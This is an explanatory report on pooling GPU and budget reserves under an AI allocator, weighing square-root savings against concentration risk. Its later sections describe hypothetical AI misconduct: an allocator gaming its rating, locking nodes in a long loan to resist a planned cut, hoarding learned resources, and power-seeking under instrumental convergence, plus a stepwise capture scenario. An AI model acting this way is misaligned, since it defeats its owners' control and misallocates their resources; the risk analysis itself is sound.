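# Central reserves of compute and budget controlled by an AI: whether pooling reduces hoarding or concentrates it

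## What a central reserve is, and what counts as hoarding

A central reserve is a stock of computing capacity or money that an organisation keeps unused in one place, so that many teams can request some of it when they need more than they planned. The usual alternative is the local margin, a stock that one team keeps for itself. Retailers face the same choice when they decide whether to store spare goods in every shop or in one shared warehouse.

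Organisations that give work to AI agents have to decide how much compute and cash to hold in reserve in case of a bad week, who keeps the reserve and who allocates it. An AI system could allocate it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a language model in a loop that plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Every turn of the loop uses processor time, and some turns cost money. Financial-technology firms are introducing corporate cards that let agents pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*, though businesses keep control through spending limits and approval policies.

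### Why teams keep something spare

Needs vary, and running out usually hurts a team more than holding too much, so teams tend to reserve extra. At Google, engineers declare in advance how much processor time and memory each job may use. Google's software can slow a job that goes over its processor limit and kill one that goes over its memory limit, so people ask for more than they need. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) treats this as what a "rational user" does. Google tried charging teams for what they reserved rather than what they used, and capping each team's total, but both measures had only limited effect. Where people managed the limits by hand, slack, the difference between what a job has and what it uses, was 46%.

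AI teams have a further reason to hoard, because they may not get back capacity they let go. The scarce item is the graphics processor, or GPU, the chip that trains and runs most AI models. Operators of GPU clusters cannot predict whether a new job will wait minutes or hours, according to *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026). Teams can also lose compute they were promised. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, says in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, that a large training run led the company to pause some research projects for about a quarter in 2024. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, later told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power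 is upending Silicon Valley*. Both men have since left Google, so neither is a neutral witness. Still, a team that has heard such stories has a sensible reason to keep whatever capacity it already has.

An agent working alone can also run short. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tested language models that had to solve several problems from one shared budget, so computation used on one problem was unavailable for the rest. When the budget was very tight, the models missed problems that an ideal allocation would have solved, mostly because they had already used up the budget on others. Setting aside a small part of the budget for each task would guard against this, though the benchmark measured problem-solving by models, not the behaviour of teams.

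Unlike unspent money, an idle GPU-hour cannot be saved for later, so holding compute in reserve means forgoing work every week on expensive hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that an Nvidia GPU costs over $30,000 and that the chips are scarce even inside Nvidia.

### Sixteen teams

The running example is an invented organisation with 16 AI-run teams, each of which needs 100 GPU nodes a week on average (a node is a server, usually with several GPUs in it). The standard deviation of that need is 20 nodes, so a team needs between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. Each team holds 140 nodes, 40 more than its average need, so the organisation holds 2,240 nodes, of which 640 are spare. If each node holds eight GPUs, the chips in the spare nodes cost more than $150 million at the price Fortune gives.

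One organisation governs all sixteen teams and can change any of them without asking anyone else. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. Real cases that involve outside suppliers or partner firms are harder.

### When a reserve becomes a hoard

Whether 640 is too many depends on the agreed risk of shortage. In this report, a team is hoarding if it holds more than that risk justifies, or if it refuses to release its stock when someone else needs it more.

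The size test starts from the risk of shortage that the organisation will accept. If weekly need follows a bell curve, the reserve that this risk justifies is

$$R = z\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of weekly need and $z$ is the number of standard deviations the reserve must cover. Forty nodes is two standard deviations, and need then passes 140 in about 2.3% of weeks, or one week in 44. Had the organisation agreed to a 5% risk, 33 nodes would do. At a risk of one in a thousand, the figure is 62.

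Suppose one team holds 70 spare nodes. That covers three and a half standard deviations, so the team would run short about once in 80 years. If the agreed risk was running short one week in 44, 40 nodes would be enough, and the other 30 are a hoard.

For the release test, suppose a team has 140 nodes and plans to keep 40 of them spare, which is exactly as many as it should. One week it uses only 90, so it has 50 idle: the 40 it meant to keep and 10 it happened not to need. That week a neighbour is 15 nodes short for a job with a customer waiting. If the first team refuses to lend 15 nodes that it has no use for, it is hoarding, even though it passes the size test. The team with 70 spare still keeps too many, but it may lend them freely and so do less harm than this one.

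AI-run teams may not pass the release test. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents competing for a limited number of cheap GPU hours, and pairs of agents sometimes fast-tracked each other while delaying the rest. Capturing places in a queue this way is similar to refusing to release a stock, but not the same.

Both tests are harder to apply than the arithmetic suggests. Someone outside the team must set the acceptable risk of shortage, since a team that sets its own can justify any stock. The estimate of $\sigma$ should come from recorded use, because requests already include padding. The arithmetic also assumes that demand follows a bell curve. If only the average and standard deviation of demand are known, the strongest guarantee is that need exceeds 140 nodes in at most 20% of weeks (by Cantelli's inequality, which bounds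 the risk at $1/(1+z^2)$). Guaranteeing a risk of at most 2.3% under that rule would take about 130 spare nodes. A cautious team with bursty work could therefore defend, in good faith, a reserve three times the size its neighbours consider enough.

The release test also requires someone to judge who "needs it more". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a usable substitute in *DeepShare*, a scheduler for clusters that several teams share. They score each team by dividing the GPUs it has received for its guaranteed work by its quota or its current demand for that work, whichever is smaller. A team with a quota of 140 that asks for 140 and gets 70 scores 0.5 and moves up the line. A team with the same quota that asks for 400 and gets 140 scores 1, so inflating the request gains it nothing. The score shows which team is furthest below its entitlement but not whose work is worth more, so whoever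 runs the reserve still has to judge that.

### Idle capacity that nobody is hoarding

GPU clusters are often largely idle. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* cites industry reports of 5–30% average utilisation. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored a cluster for ten days and found that GPU compute use averaged 29%, while the median request for several GPUs waited two days. Idle GPUs alongside long waits can look like hoarding.

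Much idle GPU capacity has causes other than hoarding. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of production records from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which found that idle GPUs were scattered across machines, lacked processors to go with them, were too far apart on the network for the job, or were reserved. Only the reserved GPUs are reserves in the sense used here, and the size test would still be needed to determine which reservations are excessive. The utilisation figures don't include the shortage risk that the owners had accepted, so the amount of hoarding can't be calculated from them.

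Wang and colleagues describe the case that best fits the release test. They profiled a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week, with 12 groups on fixed monthly quotas. Average GPU use was 19.8%, yet short jobs, most of which would run for less than half an hour, waited a median of 47 minutes. A group would use up its quota in a burst, and its allocation would then sit idle until its next active spell while other jobs queued behind their own limits. The quota rule blocked the release without any group having to refuse anyone, so hoarding can come from the rules as much as from the people or agents who work under them.

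### Five powers over a reserve

Whoever "controls" a reserve may hold any of five distinct powers:

1. Seeing demand: reading what each team uses, what it has queued and what it expects to need.
2. Proposing a transfer: naming a team, an amount and a period.
3. Releasing: the act that moves the nodes or the money out of the reserve.
4. Refilling: bringing stock back, by reclaiming loans, buying capacity or topping up a fund.
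5. Auditing: checking afterwards where the stock went and whether the transfers followed the rules.

One system can hold all five, or they can be split among as many as five holders. Google's Autopilot, which Rzadca and colleagues describe, partly divides them. An independent monitoring system records what each job uses, and separate programs called recommenders propose new limits. The Autopilot service picks a recommender and passes on its filtered proposals, and the Borgmaster, the cluster's central scheduler, applies them. Job owners can also set upper and lower bounds on the recommendations. This separates functions more than control, since one company runs every component and could presumably change them all.

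Release deserves the most attention, because a bad proposal does no harm if nobody acts on it. Finance chiefs seem to make a similar distinction. PYMNTS reports that 52% of them would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, while fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. The gap is only a rough measure of how much more they fear release than advice, because the two questions concern different decisions and the answers record what executives say they would accept. Control also depends on who supplies the demand figures, since someone who approves transfers based on another party's figures can end up approving exactly what that party wants.

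### From a program to an agent

The allocator is the person or system that decides who receives resources from the reserve. The term "AI allocator" covers many kinds of system, and arguments about it go wrong when one side is thinking of a formula and the other of a chatbot that can spend money.

Autopilot is a simple example. It sets a job's limit from its past use, giving recent samples more weight (for processor time, the weight halves every 12 hours). Autopilot's second method runs many variants of that calculation and uses the one that would have worked best for the job in the past. Jobs under Autopilot had slack of 23%, half the figure for manually managed jobs, and a tenth as many were severely affected by running out of memory. That is good evidence that software can safely reduce slack, but Autopilot considers each job separately and does not run a shared reserve. Ai2's *Impactful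 scheduling for GPU clusters* describes a scheduler that is closer to a shared reserve, since it divides a research institute's GPUs between projects by time budgets and fair shares.

A language model can supply the judgement while an algorithm divides the budget. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) has a model estimate, for each phase of a multi-agent job, a curve $u_i(b_i)$ showing how much quality a budget $b_i$ would buy. An algorithm then chooses the split that maximises the sum of the $u_i(b_i)$ within the total budget. At that split, one more cent would add the same estimated quality in every phase that receives money. On 150 coding tasks, with half the money an unconstrained run would spend, the method kept 94.4% of the unconstrained quality, compared with 88.1% when the language model chose the split directly.

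A model that sets the split directly is a small version of the far end of the range, where a language-model agent reads requests, weighs them and moves compute or money itself. It is still far from a central reserve, because in Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's tests the phases belonged to one job, so no rival teams competed for resources, and the task did not involve holding anything back for unknown later needs.

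### The question in two parts

The choice between local margins and a central reserve depends on how much the organisation holds in total and how much of it a single failure can affect. With local margins, the sixteen teams hold 640 spare nodes, and a failure confined to one team puts 40 at risk. Under favourable conditions, one pool of 160 would give the same weekly protection against shortage, but a single failure could affect all 160. An outsider could seize the allocator (capture), the allocator could send nodes to the wrong uses (misdirection), or it could resist having the reserve drawn down or taken away (defence of the stock).

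People who favour pooling under an AI argue that one allocator watching all sixteen teams can keep the total reserve low and move capacity faster than any committee. Those who would keep the stocks separate accept more idle nodes to avoid creating a single stock worth seizing. Others would pool the stock but give someone else control over releases, so that the AI could see demand and propose transfers but not move nodes by itself.

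## The case for pooling: one shared reserve can be smaller than many separate ones

Sixteen teams rarely all need extra compute in the same week. When one team needs 130 nodes, another may need only 85, and a shared reserve can cover the first team's need with nodes the second leaves unused. With separate reserves, each team has to hold enough for its own weeks of high demand.

### The square root of the number of teams

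Suppose the teams' needs are independent, so that a busy week for one team doesn't make a busy week for another more or less likely. The variance of their total need (the square of its standard deviation) is then the sum of the teams' variances. If each team's need has a standard deviation of 20 nodes, its variance is 400. Sixteen teams together have a variance of 6,400, so the standard deviation of their total need is √6,400 = 80 nodes, only four times that of a single team.

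For $n$ teams, each covering $z$ standard deviations, the two reserves are

$$R_{\text{separate}} = n z \sigma \qquad\qquad R_{\text{pooled}} = z \sigma \sqrt{n}$$

With two standard deviations of cover, sixteen teams need 640 nodes in separate margins but 2 × 20 × √16 = 160 in a pool. Pooling cuts the reserve by half with four teams, by three quarters with sixteen and by 90% with a hundred. The 480 nodes saved with sixteen teams would hold about $115 million of chips.

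Maister's *Centralisation of Inventories and the "Square Root Law"* (1976) discusses what happens to stock when one central warehouse replaces several field warehouses. Under this law, total inventory is proportional to the square root of the number of stocking locations. Eppen's *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (1979) also considers shortages, deriving the expected cost of idle stock and unmet demand when several locations combine their demand.

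Pooling also reduces shortages. Each team with a margin of 40 nodes runs short only one week in 44, but with sixteen teams, at least one runs short in about 31% of weeks, usually while hundreds of nodes sit idle elsewhere. With a pool of 160 nodes, a quarter of the separate margins combined, the organisation runs short in 2.3% of weeks, and average unmet need falls from 2.7 nodes a week to 0.7.

Pooling reduces the reserve even when needs do not follow a bell curve, because the variances of independent needs add whatever their distribution. Under the cautious rule that uses only the average and standard deviation, sixteen separate margins total about 2,100 nodes, while one pool with the same guarantee would need a margin of about 520.

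The figure of 160 assumes that teams give back nodes they are not using, so a team that needs only 85 in a quiet week lets another team use the other 15. If every team kept its basic 100 regardless, the pool alone would have to cover every overrun. A pool of 160 would then run short nearly one week in four, and matching the original protection would take roughly 230 nodes, which is still little more than a third of 640.

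A pool can also cover jobs that are too big for any single margin. If a team suddenly needs 60 extra nodes, its own 40 are not enough, and the other fifteen margins help only if their owners lend them. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran into a small version of this problem in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* They had 64 trial runs with which to improve four parts of an AI agent's instructions. An even split gave each part 16 runs, which was too few for their method to accept a single change, so the agent ended up unchanged. When they used 32 runs on the part that tells the agent how to correct itself, its success rate on household tasks rose from 64% to 76%. Using all 64 there gave 72%, a gain that was not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also knew which part to concentrate on only because they had tested each one separately. An allocator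 that concentrates resources has to use some of them to find out where the rest should go.

### Pools that companies already run

Alibaba Cloud sells access to thousands of AI models, and it used to give each model its own GPUs. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, report that 94% of the 779 models they examined received 1.35% of the requests while occupying 17.7% of some 30,000 GPUs. Their system lets models share a GPU by switching between them partway through an answer. It serves 47 models with 213 GPUs, down from 1,192, a cut of 82%. GPU utilisation rose from 13–34% to 48%, and the researchers saw no missed service targets in 70 hours of monitoring.

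That is a large saving, but it does not test the square-root rule. A model with its own GPU occupies the whole chip even if hardly anyone uses it, so sharing would have saved chips even with perfectly steady demand. The 82% also refers to all the GPUs, not just the spare ones. Alibaba still keeps spare GPUs in the shared cluster for peaks and breakdowns.

Meta's experience is closer to that of the sixteen teams. Its engineers used to choose which data-centre region would run each training job, and in the most overloaded region high-priority work needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler that took over this choice. It keeps one queue for all regions and moves training data to regions with available GPUs. High-priority demand in the most overloaded region fell to 0.98 times its supply of GPUs.

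Meta also fills its spare capacity with lowest-priority jobs. Teams can submit these even after using up their quotas, and the scheduler saves their progress and stops them when more important work arrives. A team could fill its own 40 spare nodes the same way only if it had enough low-priority work, while a pool can draw on work from every team.

### What an automatic allocator adds

Meta's engineers made individually reasonable choices without seeing what everyone else was about to choose. An allocator that reads every team's queue can see when one team has spare capacity that another needs. It can also lend 15 nodes for an afternoon, which a committee that meets once a week cannot do.

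*Firepool* (Goyal, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system that keeps GPU workspaces ready for the short jobs that AI agents run. Creating a new workspace takes 20 to 35 seconds when the software it needs is already on the machine, and minutes when it is not. During a sampled 14-hour peak, 94.7% of 3,206 requests got a workspace that was already waiting. In a three-hour burst of about 2,500 jobs, the jobs waited for permission to use more GPUs under their quota, not for workspaces. Once software can hand over capacity this fast, how long a team waits depends on the approval rules.

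Goyal and colleagues also explain how an allocator should size a reserve. Many automatic controllers shrink a pool when its machines are idle. A reserve is idle by design, so such a controller would shrink it just before the burst it is meant for. LinkedIn's software instead sizes the pool based on the queue of waiting work, up to a fixed number of GPUs.

The same speed gives teams less reason to fear that they won't get back the nodes they lend. LinkedIn's pool can borrow GPUs that another group has reserved but isn't using, and it returns them within about 30 seconds on request. Meta guarantees that a team within its quota can start its training jobs within a set time. A team that can rely on such promises gains very little by holding 40 idle nodes, and little more by padding its request. Google's Autopilot already trims padding safely, though one job at a time.

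A program can also apply one written rule to everyone. The rule could still take compute away from a team, as Google has done, but the team would know in advance when to expect it and could plan.

These systems follow rules and solve equations that engineers wrote, and none is an AI agent in the sense of a language model that weighs requests. They are good evidence for automatic pooling, which ordinary software can provide, but they aren't enough to justify putting an agent in charge. Supporters of doing so make two further arguments, one about motive and one about judgement.

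### An allocator without a career

An organisation could put a manager in charge of the pool, but the manager may have career reasons to want it to be large. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) models officials as people who try to make their bureau's budget as large as possible. Niskanen argued that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget. He argued that a larger budget also makes it easier to make changes, so public-spirited officials want one too.

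In Niskanen's model, a bureau offers its sponsor, such as a legislature, a whole package of services for a lump sum. The sponsor can only accept or refuse, so the bureau can keep expanding until the sponsor gains nothing from the deal. In one of his examples, a competitive industry would produce 100 units for 10,000, while a bureau facing the same demand and costs produces about 167 units for 19,444. Niskanen developed the theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) and concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

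A manager whose standing depends on the size of the reserve has a reason to keep it at 160 nodes when 120 would be enough. An AI allocator has no salary or rank to lose if the organisation cuts the reserve. Pooling could therefore turn sixteen small hoards into one large one if a person controls the reserve, but on this argument it would not if an AI does.

Economists dispute Niskanen's premise. David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, imagines an official with a budget of $10 million who must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms, leaving only $100,000 for his own salary, his secretary and the office rent. A much smaller budget with fewer obligations could suit him better. Friedman's point counts against Niskanen's account of bureaus in general, but it makes the worry about reserves worse, because a reserve consists entirely of uncommitted resources, which is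 the kind of budget Friedman's official would want.

### How an allocation agent divides a fixed total

When two teams are within their quotas and both need more nodes, someone has to judge whose work would gain more from them. In ZEBRA, a method by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, a language model makes that estimate and an algorithm decides the split.

Their test job is a piece of coding with four phases: planning, breaking the task down, writing the program and refining it. For each phase, the language model estimates how much text the phase must generate to reach about half of its potential quality, and how much to reach about 90%. Text costs money, so these estimates become amounts of money. The model also estimates a ceiling $a_i$, the most that the phase can contribute. The method then fits a curve to the estimates:

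$$f_i(x) = a_i\,(1 - e^{-b_i x})$$

Here $x$ is the money that phase $i$ receives, and $b_i$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. Each extra cent buys less than the one before.

An ordinary algorithm then divides the budget. It sets a minimum amount of quality that each additional cent must buy, and gives each phase money until the next cent would buy less than that. It raises the minimum if the shares add up to more than the budget and lowers it if they add up to less. A phase gets nothing if its first cent would buy less than the minimum.

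The same calculation works for teams that compete for nodes. Suppose the pool can release 30 nodes. Team A would get half of its possible gain from 7 nodes and 90% from 23. Team B would need 14 and 46 nodes for the same shares of its own gain. B's finished job is worth 60% as much as A's. The algorithm gives A 18 nodes and B 12, because one more node would then add the same value to either team. If the pool had only 10 nodes to release, A would get all of them, because B's first node adds less than A's next one until A has 12.

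ZEBRA did better on the coding tasks than asking the language model directly how to split the money between phases. With half the money, ZEBRA kept 94.4% of the quality reached without a budget limit when it maximised the product of the phases' contributions, and 92.0% when it maximised their sum. The direct split kept 88.1%. With 80% of the money, the product version kept 98.1% and the direct split 94.3%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on several pieces of evidence, the scores at half the money were 92.4% for ZEBRA and 82.9% for the direct split.

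Most of the difference seems to come from the algorithm. When the researchers gave the model the fitted curves and let it choose the split, the score fell by about four points. On its own, the model put about half the money into refinement whether the task was easy or hard. It also left 30% of the budget in phases that could not spend it, compared with 20% for ZEBRA. In a shared reserve, that unspendable money would be slack.

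These results support using a language model to make estimates more than to control the budget, and even the estimates may not always be necessary. Splitting the budget in proportion to what each phase used in past runs did about as well as the sum version, and on HotpotQA an equal split matched ZEBRA. An organisation whose teams do similar work every week might do nearly as well using its own records instead of a model's estimates.

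At the half-money level, the estimates themselves cost about a third as much as the budget they divided. On HotpotQA, no significant advantage remained when they were paid for out of that budget. But a coding task in these tests cost about a cent, and a model call is a trivial expense compared with a week of GPU time. ZEBRA beat the direct split with several models making the estimates, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result is not specific to gpt-4o, the older model in the main tests.

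ZEBRA also divides the money only once, before work starts, while a reserve has to divide it again every day.

### What the argument depends on

The case for one pool under an AI relies on four conditions.

1. The teams' needs are not strongly correlated. If one product launch pushed all sixteen teams over plan in the same week, their extra needs would add up instead of cancelling out, and the pool would have to be closer to 640 nodes than to 160.

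2. Teams make honest requests. In Niskanen's model, a bureau with more money than it needs has no reason to find out its lowest possible cost, let alone reveal it. ZEBRA avoids this problem because the phases of a job do not lobby, but teams might. If team B claimed that its job was worth twice what it really was, its share of the 30 nodes would rise from 12 to 17. Records of past use can expose a team that asks for too many nodes, but they cannot show that it has exaggerated the value of its work.

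3. The pool pays out. A team that has waited two days for nodes it was entitled to will go back to keeping its own. If all sixteen did so, the organisation would hold 640 spare nodes in the teams and 160 in the pool, which is worse than where it began.

4. The allocator wants nothing from the stock. The lack of a salary removes one motive, but other motives are possible, and only tests of how AI systems behave can show whether they have them. The organisation could even create a motive by accident. An allocator that runs its own jobs on the pool has a use for spare nodes. An allocator whose rating drops whenever the pool runs dry has a reason to refuse reasonable requests and to ask for a bigger reserve, much as Niskanen's officials do.

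## The case against pooling: one large stock is worth more to whoever controls it

A pool of 160 nodes is a quarter of the combined size of the sixteen margins it replaces, but four times the size of any one of them, which worries people who would keep the stocks separate. At $30,000 a GPU, one team's margin holds nearly $10 million of chips and the pool holds about $38 million, all of which can be directed at once by whoever controls the allocator. The owners can be worse off without losing any machines if the nodes are busy with the wrong work in the week the owners need them.

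### Capture, misdirection and defence of the stock

An intruder could begin a capture by stealing the login of the engineer who maintains the allocator. On a Friday evening the intruder registers a seventeenth team with an ordinary name and files an urgent request for 120 nodes. The request breaks none of the allocator's rules, so the allocator releases the nodes. The intruder uses them until Monday, when somebody compares the list of teams with the staff directory. Stealing one team's login would have yielded at most 40 spare nodes, and the team might have noticed sooner.

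Someone inside the organisation can also capture the allocator. A manager who may edit its instructions could add a line that puts one team's requests first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such cases as misuse, where the system may work exactly as its designers intended and the harm comes from the person directing it. Improving the allocator's behaviour therefore offers little protection, since an allocator that follows instructions faithfully will also follow those of whoever has captured it.

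The way the owners rate the allocator can lead it to misdirect resources. Suppose they rate it by the share of requests it fills within an hour. Fifteen teams each ask for 10 nodes to speed up routine work, and a sixteenth asks for 100 to repair a service that customers rely on. Filling the fifteen small requests uses 150 of the pool's 160 nodes and scores 94%. Filling the large one first leaves room for only six of the others and scores 44%. An allocator that maximises its rating will therefore fill the small requests and leave the customers waiting.

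A measure can be defective without any break-in or malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls a measure defective if at least one of the policies that score best on it is unacceptable to the people it is meant to serve. An inaccurate measure can pass this test. A rating that was always twice the true value plus ten would still rank every choice correctly, so maximising it would maximise the value. A good track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people change their behaviour once a measure affects them. For example, teams that learn how the allocator works will split a request for 40 nodes into four requests for 10.

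An allocator can also learn to value the stock itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and picked up the goal of collecting keys. In an environment full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. An allocator that learned its job while nodes were scarce might likewise keep gathering them once they were plentiful.

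Thorstad himself doubts that a modern language model would make this mistake. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, it answered that hoarding keys without using them would be counterproductive. This is some reassurance that the model can recognise the mistake in conversation, but an allocator would have to avoid it for months, and its rating might reward hoarding.

Pooling makes misdirection easier to correct, because the owners have one rating rule to check instead of sixteen, but every team suffers until they correct it.

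An allocator can defend its stock without openly disobeying anyone. Suppose the owners have chosen to lower its rating whenever the pool runs dry, which happens in 2.3% of weeks with 160 nodes and would happen in 6.7% with 120. If they announce that they will cut the pool from 160 nodes to 120 next month, that rating gives the allocator a motive to resist. Before the cut, it lends 40 nodes to one team on a six-month reservation, for a job that cannot stop halfway. When the date comes, the owners find that the cut would destroy the team's work. The allocator had the authority to make the loan, so the owners would struggle to tell whether it was defending the stock or being ordinarily cautious.

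### The average loss and the worst loss

Suppose every holder, whether a team's agent or the central allocator, has a 5% chance of failing in one of these ways in a given year, and that the owners lose everything the holder has when it fails. The expected loss is 16 × 40 × 0.05 = 32 nodes a year with separate margins and 160 × 0.05 = 8 nodes a year with a pool.

The chance of a large loss favours separate margins. If failures are independent, the organisation loses 160 nodes or more only when at least four of the sixteen holders fail in the same year:

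$$P(\text{4 or more fail}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{16}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{16-k} \approx 0.7\%$$

The pool loses its 160 nodes with probability 5%, about seven times as often.

The standard deviation of the loss, a third measure, is about 35 nodes under both arrangements. The variance of the loss grows with the square of each stock's size, and sixteen stocks of 40 have the same sum of squares as one stock of 160. The square-root rule therefore makes the pool just small enough to offset the concentration. A pool of 640 nodes, the same total as the sixteen stocks, would have a standard deviation four times as large.

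*Centralization versus decentralization* (Schmitt, Sun and colleagues, 2015) analyses a case where pooling has no such compensation. In its model, a company knows demand in advance but its supply may fail. Demand is steady, so pooling does not help by smoothing peaks, while separate stocks still spread the risk of disruption. Separate stocks therefore reduce the variance of costs and are the better design, the reverse of the classical result for uncertain demand. The sixteen teams have uncertain needs and holders that may fail, so neither result settles their case.

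An average also treats four losses of 40 nodes as equal to one loss of 160, which is wrong for any job that needs many nodes at once. An intruder whose program needs 100 nodes running together would have to hold three margins at the same time, but only one pool. The chance that at least three of the sixteen holders fail during a year is 4.3%, not far below the pool's 5%, but three unrelated failures in different months do not give one intruder 120 nodes at once. The intruder would have to coordinate the attacks, and every attempt is another chance to get caught.

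The owners face the same threshold when they need the nodes themselves. An urgent repair might take 100 nodes. If the pool has failed, the owners have no reserve. If three separate margins have failed instead, 520 spare nodes remain, and the repair can go ahead once three teams agree to lend.

Manufacturers face this problem when they rely on a single supplier. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown* describes a fire that shut a Philips plant, the only source of certain microchips for the telecoms company Ericsson. The shortage disrupted production for months and cost Ericsson $400 million in sales. Because the plant was a supplier rather than a reserve, the case shows only how much damage the failure of a single source can do. Chopra and Sodhi (2014), in *Reducing the Risk of Supply Chain Disruptions*, advise companies to limit their losses by avoiding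 "too much centralization of resources", which implies that some centralization is acceptable.

### Guarding one stock, or sixteen copies of one guard

Supporters of pooling reply that one stock is easier to watch and guard. The organisation has one set of permissions and one log to check, and it can concentrate the security effort that it would otherwise spread over sixteen teams. To make a loss of 160 nodes as rare as it is with separate margins, this would have to cut the pool's chance of failure from 5% to 0.7%. The expected loss would then be about one node a year. A sevenfold improvement is a lot to expect, though perhaps not if the teams had been guarding their own margins in their spare time.

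A larger stock also attracts more attacks. If an attack has a 5% chance of success, it yields two nodes on average against one margin and eight against the pool. The owners would have to cut the chance of a successful attack on the pool to 1.25% to make it no more tempting than a margin. Even that would not be enough for an intruder who needs 100 nodes at once, because a single margin would be useless to them.

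The case for separate stocks also has a weakness, because the 0.7% figure assumes independent failures. Sixteen teams may well run their agents on the same AI model, and a flaw in that model, or one deceptive message that works on it, could then affect all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about whole societies, where dependence on shared models or infrastructure can turn isolated failures into correlated ones.

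If a fifth of each agent's 5% risk came from a cause that hits all sixteen at once, the organisation would have a 1% chance each year of losing all 640 spare nodes. Its chance of losing at least 160 would rise from 0.7% to 1.3%. If the whole risk were shared, it would have a 5% chance of losing all 640, which is worse than the pool on every measure except the chance of losing 160 or more, which would be the same. Separate stocks offer the protection their supporters claim only if the holders differ in relevant ways, such as which model they run on and who can change their instructions.

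### The nodes outside the reserve

The sixteen teams also have 1,600 working nodes, since each needs 100 in an average week. An allocator that can also reassign those controls 1,760 nodes instead of the 160 in the reserve.

A team's own agent could also misuse its 100 working nodes, but the organisation has those sixteen agents whether it pools or not, so the allocator's power is an additional risk. An allocator with a 5% chance of failure and control of 1,760 nodes adds an expected loss of 88 nodes, nearly three times the 32 expected from separate margins. Pooling is then worse on average as well as in the worst case. Its advantage on average disappears once the allocator can reassign about 480 working nodes, or 30% of what the teams use.

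The figures below use a 5% chance of failure for every holder and exclude the working nodes that the teams' own agents control in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Most that one cause can take | Expected loss | Chance of losing 160 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen margins, independent failures | 40 | 32 | 0.7% |
| Sixteen margins, a fifth of the risk shared | 640 | 32 | 1.3% |
| Sixteen margins, all of the risk shared | 640 | 32 | 5% |
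| One pool | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| One pool, allocator can reassign working nodes | 1,760 | 88 | 5% |

An organisation can move from the fourth row to the fifth without deciding to, because a pool of 160 relies on the working nodes that teams hand back in quiet weeks. Those returns average about 8 nodes a team, or 128 in all, so an allocator that may recall only idle nodes directs about 290 nodes in a typical week, far fewer than 1,760. But if the allocator uses its own readings to judge which nodes are idle, the limit on its power depends on those readings being accurate.

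The owners could instead choose the larger pool of roughly 230 nodes, which lets every team keep its basic 100. The extra 70 nodes cost about $17 million in chips. In return, the owners get a rule that the allocator never touches a working node, which anyone can check.

### Why a reserve would help with almost any goal

The allocator that sheltered 40 nodes from a cut did so because of a badly chosen rating. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a wide range of goals would give it a similar reason to hold on to compute. Their argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain things help an agent achieve almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012 and counted resources among those things. Spare compute fits this description because an agent could use it to serve customers, run experiments or keep itself running.

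The best-known formal treatment is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, each of which carries some reward. They measure how much power a state gives by asking how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

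Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the present state $s$, and $V_R^*$ is the total reward the agent could collect from there by acting perfectly. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

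Suppose that handing over the reserve leads to one possible outcome, while keeping it lets the allocator choose among four others. If nothing is known about the allocator's goal, each of the five outcomes is equally likely to serve that goal best, so there is a four in five chance that the best outcome requires keeping the reserve. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For every goal that favours the smaller set of options, they swap rewards between states to construct another that favours the larger set. Goals that favour keeping options open are therefore at least as common, and usually more common.

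The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, so they bear on whether an AI would defend the stock. Turner and colleagues "conjecture", but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The theorems apply only to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal.

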